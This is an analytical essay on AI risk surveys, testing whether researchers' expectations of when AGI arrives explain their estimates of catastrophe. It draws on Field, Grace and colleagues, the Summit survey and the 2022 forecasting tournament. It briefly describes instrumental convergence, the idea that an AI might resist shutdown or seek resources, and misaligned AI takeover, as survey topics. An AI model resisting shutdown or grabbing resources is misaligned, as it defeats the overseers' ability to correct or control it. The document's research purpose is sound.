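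Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe. It is the idea that a sufficiently capable AI might resist being switched off, or try to gain resources, whatever its designers built it to do. For example, an AI built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

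The correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with the term would account for about 5% of the variation in answers, and with around 90 respondents the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.42 to −0.02. The seven safety researchers could produce most of this correlation. They were far less likely than average to call the risks overstated, and if their familiarity with the term was 1.5 standard deviations above average, their answers alone would give a correlation of nearly −0.2. So knowing the term may have almost nothing to do with concern among ordinary academics and engineers.

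If the link is real, timelines probably do not explain it. Instrumental convergence is an argument about what advanced AI would do, not when it will arrive. Someone could learn the argument and become more worried without changing their timelines. In a mediation analysis with timelines as the mediator, that added worry would be part of the direct effect.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. But people who already find AI alarming have more reason to read that literature, so knowing its vocabulary could be a result of their concern. The same survey included a small experiment on the effect of reading. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts: an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future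 scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

The Aschenbrenner excerpt is the closest the survey comes to an experiment on timelines, because it presents powerful AI as near. At least one reader rejected it outright, comparing its extrapolations to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of how years of experience might change someone's views. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change.

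### Seniority, employer and time spent thinking about AI

Grace and colleagues surveyed far more people, and the appendices to the 2025 version of their paper break down some answers by seniority. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on when researchers expected HLMI.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests. The comparison split researchers into quarters by citations or by years, with only 36 to 65 people in each, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years. The format of the question mattered much more. Researchers asked for the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability after a fixed number of years put it 34 years away.

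On risk, Grace and colleagues compared how many researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
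| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Citation counts make little difference to how concerned researchers are. Those with long experience are slightly less concerned, and because the groups overlap, the difference between newcomers and veterans is larger than the table suggests. This could be an effect of age or generation rather than of what veterans know. Either way, it doesn't fit the idea that deeper technical engagement makes people more worried.

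Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and both medians were also 5% on the questions that asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, giving it a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. Like Field's survey, this one shows no sign that people in industry are more worried than academics, although people in industry were less likely to take part.

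The survey has a question on how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough measure of engagement with AI's dangers, as opposed to AI itself. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives the wording of the options in its *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. "Very little" meant that respondents could not remember thinking about the subject, "a lot" that they had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" that it had been a particular interest. About 10% chose "a great deal".

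Grace and colleagues report three results for this measure, and they don't agree. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. On the question about HLMI's long-run impact, both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. But in another table, 71% of those who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance. The 71% cannot be right if the median is 5%, because at least half the group must then have answered 5% or lower. The medians are the safer guide, since they are at least consistent with 38% of the whole sample giving 10% or more. They suggest that people who have thought more about the subject are somewhat more worried or no different. Grace and colleagues add that being worried may lead people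 to think about the subject more.

The low-thought group's answers support AI Impacts' argument that alarmed safety researchers do not drive the survey's headline figure. But people in this group had at most discussed the subject a few times, and they gave the same 5% as the whole sample, so their answers can hardly rest on much study of the question. Some may reflect a habit of choosing small round numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a finding by Karger and colleagues that the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and were far lower when it came with example odds of unlikely events. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most machine-learning researchers probably are not, so part of any gap between their estimates may reflect that difference rather than different views about AI.

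One contrast in the survey fits the timelines explanation, but it is between regions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. When respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist, the regional medians were both 5%. If people differ over risk because they differ over whether and when AI will arrive, their answers should converge once they all assume it arrives. The pattern may be partly due to rounding, since so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, and the regions surely differ in much besides timelines. Still, it shows how timelines could affect risk estimates in a comparison where technical engagement is not the cause.

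### Similar dates, different fears

Most of these surveys lack either a proper date for advanced AI or a proper probability of catastrophe. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* has both for four groups, but its data are from 2012 and 2013. Respondents answered its risk question on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, with no deadline.

| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
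|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

The people who expected HLMI soonest were also the most worried. Among the other groups, the link between earlier dates and greater worry nearly disappears. The philosophy conference's median date was only two years before those of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors, but its average estimate of catastrophe was two to three times as high. Using other points on the timeline doesn't strengthen the link. The Greek researchers had the earliest median date for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2020, and the lowest estimate of catastrophe.

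Müller and Bostrom describe the two conference groups as "theoretical" and the other two as "technical". This is slightly misleading, because they note that the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work. The two conference groups shared enough interest in where AI was ultimately heading to attend a meeting about it. They also knew Müller and Bostrom as organisers of those meetings and replied at much higher rates (65% and 49%) than the Greek association (10%) and the highly cited authors (29%). The worried groups may therefore differ from the others in who chose to answer as well as in what they believed.

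The 2022 tournament offers a similar comparison across subjects. For extinction from AI by 2100, Grace and colleagues give medians of 2% for experts on nuclear weapons and biological threats and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general, compared with 3% for AI experts. All three are far above the superforecasters' median, and the specialist groups' uncertainty ranges overlap. Most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters therefore seems to be present among specialists in other catastrophes, even though they don't specialize in AI.

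Several surveys of technical people are less useful here because they covered danger but not dates. Grace and colleagues summarise two. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5% of those eligible replied, and 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. A year later, the polling firm Generation Lab found that 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. Neither result can be used to compare more and less engaged people. A 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 American voters does allow a comparison, though the engagement it measured was very basic. The roughly one third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not.

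### Staff at frontier laboratories

Staff at frontier laboratories are the group that matters most for the technical version of the claim, but they are also the group with the least data. No survey devoted to them appears to report both their timelines and their estimates of catastrophe, although the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes some of them among its experts.

The nearest substitute is a set of interviews with 25 researchers, which Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had previously, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The interviews were about AI systems that could do AI research themselves, and whether these might set off an "intelligence explosion",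 in which each generation of AI builds a better one ever faster.

Most of the frontier staff saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics. The timelines explanation predicts this pattern. Seventeen participants also feared that AI would advance faster than people could learn to understand or control it, which is a version of the preparation argument.

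Field and colleagues did not ask for dates or probabilities, however, so we can't tell from the interviews how much sooner lab staff expect powerful AI or how much more dangerous they think it is. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, and ten of them came through recommendations and professional contacts. A person could see automated research as a top risk and still think catastrophe unlikely, if they think the other risks are even lower. The result need not conflict with Field's earlier survey, in which industry staff were the most dismissive group, because the survey's industry respondents could work for any company that uses machine learning.

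Participants explained the divide in different ways. One who had left a frontier company credited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and the memory of past objections that turned out to be wrong. This would be a real effect of technical engagement. Others described effects of the workplace. They said laboratory leaders encourage their staff to discuss these scenarios, while a doctoral student said that academics who raise them risk looking like cranks. Some said that strong believers in rapid progress leave universities for the laboratories, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that surveys of researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. If believers become lab staff, short timelines are partly a cause of technical engagement, and comparing lab staff with outsiders will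 overstate how much the work itself changes their views.

On present evidence, people who study AI's risks tend to expect AGI sooner and to be more concerned, and the difference in concern looks too large for timelines alone to explain. There is no clear pattern of this kind among people who build AI systems. Published researchers with more citations or an industry job don't give earlier dates or higher risk estimates than others, and those with long experience give slightly lower risk estimates, so there is little extra concern for timelines to explain. People who build the most advanced systems may be an exception, since the few frontier staff in the interviews tended to expect faster progress and to take its dangers seriously. This is the only group whose technical work itself might raise their risk estimates by leading them to expect AGI sooner, and nobody seems to have published the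 numbers needed to test that.

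## Correlations between timelines and risk among individuals

The timelines explanation requires that people who expect AI sooner also see more danger in it. Correlations among individuals test this better than comparisons between occupations, because safety researchers and academics differ in much besides their timelines, but few people have published any. The most direct one comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders and thinkers on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly.

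Each attendee gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median answer was 2033. Attendees also gave the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the average 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The correlation between the AGI year and this probability was −0.25, so attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates.

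### What a correlation of −0.25 means

The squared correlation is 0.06, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. The standard deviation of those estimates was 24.2 percentage points, and it would still be about 23.4 among attendees who gave the same year for AGI. Attendees with nearly the same timelines gave risk estimates that covered almost the whole scale.

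With only 59 people, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.48 to 0.01. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relation to timelines accounting for almost a quarter of the variance.

A weak correlation can still have a steep slope. Half of the attendees gave years between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 years. Risk estimates would then be about 1.6 points higher for each year earlier (0.25 × 24.2 ÷ 3.7), or 8 points higher for five years. This is somewhat steeper than McAleese's guess that extra alignment research is worth one point a year, but the true slope could be anywhere from about zero to 3 points. The slope also can't stay the same for much later dates, because the line would reach zero risk in the mid-2050s.

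The risk question did not mention AI, so someone very worried about engineered pandemics could give a high answer for reasons unrelated to AGI. Attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence. These differences add variation that timelines cannot explain, which weakens the correlation.

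On another survey question, which concerned AI more directly, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. This fits the timelines explanation, but the answers are judgements about priorities, and a person could think takeover very likely and still prefer to fund a more neglected problem.

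### What a narrow sample can hide

Every attendee's median year for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045. Correlations with a variable shrink when a sample covers only a small part of that variable's range, an effect called restriction of range.

Suppose that in the general population, each additional year a person expects AGI to take lowers their risk estimate by one percentage point, and that other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 15 points. If people's expected dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years, the correlation between date and risk is −0.71, and timelines account for 50% of the variance in risk estimates. In a group whose dates have a standard deviation of only 4 years, the correlation falls to −0.26 and timelines account for 7% of the variance, even though each year still lowers the estimate by one point and other factors still add the same variation.

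Applying the same arithmetic in reverse to the Summit's correlation of −0.25 would give −0.61 in a broader population with dates three times as spread out, if the slope and scatter stayed the same. They might not, because people who expect AGI around 2100 differ from Summit attendees in more than their dates, and a straight-line fit is unreliable so far from the data. The correction shows that the Summit result is compatible with a strong correlation elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

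The narrow range also removes one way timelines affect risk estimates. Someone whose median year for AGI is 2045 or earlier will usually think it very likely by 2100, so attendees hardly differed over whether it would arrive by then. The correlation among them mainly reflects exposure and preparation.

Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular set of views, which one critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The same critic complained that the recommended reading had promoted some of the conclusions the survey then reported as a consensus. Another pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who are concerned about it. They disputed the influence of the reading, because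 attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

That reply addresses whether the event changed people's answers, but not selection, which can distort a correlation as well as an average. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might join the field even with a risk estimate of 10%, because the problem seems urgent, while someone who expects it in 2045 might join only if they think it very dangerous. Attendees who expect AGI late would then be more worried than is typical of people who expect it late, which would hide part of any tendency for people with earlier dates to worry more.

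### Interviews with a wider range of researchers

A broader sample would include people who think AGI will never happen. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, analysed 40- to 60-minute interviews with 97 AI researchers. Gates asked when, if ever, AI might be able to replace all current human jobs, and presented two arguments for concern, one about the alignment problem and one about the incentive highly intelligent systems would have to avoid being shut off. Interviewees counted as sympathetic if they thought both arguments were valid.

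Believing that AGI would happen was close to a prerequisite for concern, and people who expected it sooner were more interested in working on alignment. But Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when interviewees had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, and only 55 people were asked. Their answers also had little relation to whether they found the arguments valid. The result on belief in AGI is therefore more informative than the one on dates. It suggests that timelines matter most at the sceptical end, where people differ over whether AGI will arrive at all.

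Gates did not control for expertise when relating timelines to concern, but compared each with measures of professional standing. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the two arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to believe that AGI would happen (0.27 among 71). Having more influential publications was also weakly correlated with shorter timelines. The timelines explanation predicts this pattern if professional standing is a fair stand-in for technical engagement.

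These two correlations limit how much belief in AGI can explain the link between university rank and acceptance of the arguments. A standard mediation calculation would attribute at most about 70% of the link to belief in AGI, even if belief and acceptance were almost perfectly correlated. If they correlated at 0.5, the share would be about 31%. Both figures are rough, because the samples were small and Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the chance that some would appear by luck.

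The interviews also show that people's timelines can be unstable. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would in the same conversation. Two of those estimates were under 50 years. This instability is one source of the random error that makes timelines look less important than they are.

Field found a strong correlation between calling AGI too far away to worry about and other beliefs about AI safety. This is weaker evidence because agreement with that statement partly reflects how worried people are, and the calculation pools safety researchers with everyone else.

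### The public data

Two larger sets of individual answers could give a much better estimate, but nobody seems to have published the correlation from either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* offers the anonymised answers to its survey for download and invites readers to analyse them. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* used those answers to compare researchers by characteristics such as experience and exposure to arguments about AI, but not by their timelines.

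An analyst should calculate the correlation separately for each of the two wordings of the HLMI question. In 2022 the combined forecast was 29 years among people asked for a number of years and 46 among people asked for a probability, so pooling the two groups would add a 17-year difference caused by the wording. The risk answers are easier to use because, according to AI Impacts, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered a question about extremely bad outcomes, whichever versions of the other questions they received.

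The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains anonymised forecasts from the 2022 tournament and lists which participants were superforecasters and which were experts, with the experts' specialties. Researchers could therefore correlate timelines with risk separately among superforecasters and among AI experts. A strong correlation within both groups could not be merely a by-product of experts having both shorter timelines and higher risk estimates.

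Someone who expects AGI soon should generally expect fast progress in the next few years, so the tournament's published results give an indirect test of whether short timelines are the main source of concern. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. The participants most and least concerned about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. These results count somewhat against the timelines explanation but don't rule it out, because people who expect AGI in 2045 and people who expect it in 2090 might make the same forecasts for 2030.

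### Worry as the cause of short timelines

Even a strong correlation would not show which belief came first, since worry about AI may lead people to study it and then to adopt short timelines.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found no significant correlation between familiarity with arguments for AI risk and estimates of extinction or severe disempowerment among 89 people about to hear a talk at Harvard. If worry leads people to study AI risk, those most familiar with the arguments should have given higher estimates. But the talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the median estimate before it began was already in the 40–60% range. People who were new to the subject and not alarmed had little reason to attend, so a correlation could easily exist among people in general without appearing in this audience.

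The talk itself raised estimates, mostly among people who knew little about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So about an hour of argument about the dangers of AI can change what newcomers say about risk. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares did not ask when attendees expected advanced AI. If newcomers had left expecting it sooner, as well as giving higher risk estimates, that would have suggested that alarm can shorten people's timelines, provided the talk offered no new evidence about the pace of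 progress.

### A shared community

If people adopt both their timelines and their risk estimates from a community that discusses AI risk, the two will correlate in a sample that includes members and outsiders, even if neither belief affects the other.

Some evidence suggests that community members don't simply copy what they think the group believes. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly thought that their community did. If they had adopted the view they attributed to it, their own dates would have been earlier. They may still have moved partway towards that view, and the survey can't show what they would have thought without the community.

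The Summit's narrowness helps here because all 59 attendees move in circles where people talk about existential risk. Differences between members of those circles and outsiders therefore cannot produce the correlation of −0.25. Attendees come from different camps within those circles, and they could still get both their timelines and their risk estimates from their camp. But if the true correlation at the Summit is close to the measured one, the simplest form of the community account is incomplete.

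### A general tendency to give high risks

Some people may give high probabilities to disasters of every kind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that risk forecasts in the tournament were highly correlated across topics. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A belief that AGI will arrive in 2035 does little to explain why someone is also more worried about nuclear war, so something else must account for much of the correlation.

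According to figures that readers discussed under the announcement, experts also gave a higher probability of nuclear extinction by 2100 than superforecasters did, 0.55% compared with 0.074%. The ratio is 7.4, close to the nearly eightfold ratio for AI. AGI timelines can hardly explain the nuclear gap, and whatever does explain it could also explain much of the AI gap. People alarmed by nuclear weapons may become nuclear specialists, just as people alarmed by AI may become AI safety researchers, so the cause need not be a single trait.

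One reader of the announcement suggested that personality explains the difference. Participants high in neuroticism might start from a sense that the world is dangerous, and experts willing to spend months on an unusual tournament might be especially open to unusual ideas. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed were a selected group. Nobody has reported personality scores for either group. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an opinion piece, describes the opposite temperament among machine-learning researchers, attributing their lack of concern less to a belief that AGI is far off than to an implicit sense that things go well by default.

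The correlation across topics may also reflect how people use small numbers. The middle 90% of the tournament's nonzero forecasts for human extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. Two people who think extinction very unlikely might write 1% and 0.0001%, and each would probably give a similar number for nuclear war, so they would seem to disagree about every danger by a factor of ten thousand.

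A general tendency to give high risks does not by itself make timelines and AI risk correlate. It has to affect timelines too, for instance if people who readily imagine disasters also readily imagine rapid change. The tournament data could show whether it does. Write T for the AGI date, R for AI risk and N for nuclear risk. The correlation between T and R among people with the same nuclear estimate is

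(r<sub>TR</sub> − r<sub>TN</sub> × r<sub>RN</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>TN</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>RN</sub>²))

Suppose AI risk estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with nuclear risk estimates and −0.25 with AGI dates. If people with earlier AGI dates also give higher nuclear risks, with a correlation of −0.2, then holding nuclear estimates fixed weakens the correlation between AGI dates and AI risk to −0.17. If AGI dates are unrelated to nuclear risk, holding nuclear estimates fixed strengthens that correlation to −0.31, because general pessimism was only adding noise to the AI risk estimates. In that case, general pessimism could explain much of the gap between the groups but none of the effect of timelines.

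### Evidence that could separate these accounts

Surveys that follow the same people over several years would best show whether timelines or risk estimates change first. Researchers would need to start them before respondents choose a career or join a community, and ask each time about timelines, AI risk and some unrelated danger. If people become worried first and shorten their timelines after joining, the shared community or the worry itself is more likely to explain the correlation. If their timelines shorten first, for example after the release of a striking new AI system, and their risk estimates rise later, that would support the timelines explanation.

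A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show some participants evidence about the pace of AI progress and others an argument about the dangers of advanced AI, and ask everyone for their AGI timelines and risk estimates before and after. If shorter timelines cause higher risk estimates, evidence of faster progress should raise those estimates. If the argument about danger makes people expect AGI sooner, then short timelines are at least partly a result of worry.

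The AI Impacts surveys may already contain a crude experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned each researcher a wording of the HLMI question, and one wording produced much earlier dates. If giving an earlier date leads a person to give a higher risk, researchers who received that wording should have higher average risk estimates, regardless of their temperament or friends. At 0.2 points a year, a 17-year difference would add 3.4 points. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the wording may change the date people write down without changing when they expect AI to arrive.

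## The 2022 forecasting tournament: the gap before and after assuming AGI

In a survey after its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether doubts about AGI's arrival explain the gap by having both groups assume that it arrives. Assuming AGI by 2070 removed less than a fifth of the gap on a log scale, while assuming transformative AI removed about half.

### How the tournament worked

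The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two figures are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. On AI questions, "domain experts" means these specialists, while "all experts" also includes people who study nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

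*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament. The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

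Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true, which is impossible for a question about 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. Those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. These rewards encouraged people to understand each other's views, but no prize depended directly on the accuracy of anyone's own estimate of extinction.

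In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, a ratio of only 2.7. This could mean people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also judge risk better and agree more, but the top fifth included only five domain experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. Experts who predicted superforecasters well may have done so because they thought like them.

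The tournament probably understated the gap between the groups because of who chose to take part. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and preferred to spend their time on other things. The most worried experts may also have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks.

### Estimates of risk and dates for AI

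These are the groups' median estimates for harm caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar gives the groups' forecasts for two AI milestones:

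| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| 5% and 95% points for that date | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2100 |
| People who answered | 32–34 | 9 |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46.0% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| People who answered | 27–32 | 5 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single, publicly known system that could pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges tried to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The tournament counted AGI as existing if Nick Bostrom would affirm that it did.

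The samples for these dates are small because everyone had to forecast the main risks, but most people answered only some of the other questions. With five domain experts, the median of 87% is the middle person's answer. The medians for all experts are close, though, at 45.5% for 2050 and 85% for 2100, with between 12 and 15 of them answering the AGI question.

Experts expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than superforecasters did. They also expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 rather than 2050. Karger sees these as modest differences between groups that both expected rapid progress.

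The ratio between the groups' extinction estimates falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 7.9 for 2100. Different timelines would produce this pattern, because a group that expects AGI later will see very little risk before an early deadline. The ratio between their estimates of the chance of AGI by each date also falls, from 9 to 2.2 to 1.16. If we count this second ratio as the part of the extinction gap due to timelines, it accounts for 41% of the gap on a log scale for 2030, 22% for 2050 and 7% for 2100.

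The figure for 2030 is the least reliable. The superforecasters' median estimate for that year was one in a million, and Karger says there is very little research on whether people can tell such small probabilities apart. AI well short of AGI might also cause some of the earlier disasters that participants had in mind.

### The limit for 2100

The median superforecaster gave a 74.8% chance of AGI by 2100, so certainty about AGI would raise the group's extinction estimate by a factor of at most about 1.33, from 0.38% to 0.51%. The domain experts' estimate of 3% would still be about six times as high.

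The table of catastrophe and extinction estimates allows a further split. Suppose, for simplicity, that only AGI could cause an AI catastrophe:

| Step, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Share of log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 74.8% | 87% | 1.16 | 7% |
| It causes a catastrophe | 2.8% | 13.8% | 4.8 | 76% |
| The catastrophe causes extinction | 18% | 25% | 1.4 | 16% |

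So the groups disagree mostly about whether AGI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. This is slightly surprising, because many participants dwelt on how hard it would be to kill people in remote places.

Timelines also affect the middle step, because the groups' median dates for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, imply different amounts of exposure to the risk and of time to prepare. If AGI added a small, steady risk each year, 54 years of exposure by 2100 instead of 40 would raise the risk by a factor of 1.35, which would explain another 15% of the log gap. In McAleese's rough model of alignment research, superintelligence carries a 26% risk if it arrives in 2046 and a 12% risk if it arrives in 2060. That factor of 2.2 would instead explain another 37%. In total, timelines might account for between a fifth and a little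 under half of the gap.

These additions assume that superforecasters think about danger the way McAleese does, or the way someone who expects a steady annual risk does, but nobody asked the superforecasters whether they do. Astral Codex Ten doubts that people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4% are thinking much about how many years alignment researchers will have.

### The follow-up survey

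Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 23 domain experts answered a further survey. The Institute asked how likely AGI and TAI were by 2070, and then how likely human extinction was if each arrived by then. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. TAI meant a year in which world GDP exceeded 115% of its previous peak.

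| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction by 2100 if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| Extinction by 2200 if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |
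| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 7 |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 4 | 11 |

The first row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who later took the survey, including 21 domain experts. The medians in this row are lower than those for the whole tournament. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage from the tournament report that compares the superforecasters' 1% with the full group's 0.38%. That comparison understates how much assuming AGI raised the forecasts, because among people who answered both questions, the median rose from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it, a factor of 4.4.

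When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the domain experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate rose by a larger factor, so the ratio between the two fell from 8.9 to 6. On a log scale, the gap fell from ln(8.9), or 2.19, to ln(6), or 1.79, which left 82% of it in place.

With TAI, the ratio fell to 3 and the log gap to 1.10, so the assumption removed 50%.

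The gap between experts and superforecasters grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points when both groups assumed AGI. Karger argues that percentage points matter more than ratios to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. An official who wanted to keep the risk of extinction below 5% would see no need to act on either group's original estimate. If the official expected AGI by 2070, they would need to act on the experts' estimate of 6% but not on the superforecasters' 1%.

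### Why the milestone changes the answer

The superforecasters gave the same 1% whether they assumed AGI or TAI, so the difference between removing 18% of the gap and removing 50% comes entirely from the domain experts, who gave 6% for AGI and 3% for TAI. There were only 23 of these experts, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few different answers could have changed the result a lot.

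The Institute has not reported the experts' reasons for fearing a world with TAI less, but some are plausible. If the economy grows by 15% in a year and people are still around to measure it, they have probably kept some control over events. Rapid growth might also come from many specialised systems that cannot act on their own. AI that can replace every worker sounds more capable, whoever ends up controlling it.

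The groups also disagreed much more about TAI than about AGI. The experts were 1.5 times as likely as the superforecasters to expect AGI by 2070 and 4 times as likely to expect TAI. A forecaster can think that machines will be able to do most jobs but that regulation, cost or caution will keep them from transforming the economy. That scepticism counts as doubt about timelines if the milestone is TAI, but as a low estimate of AGI's effects if the milestone is AGI.

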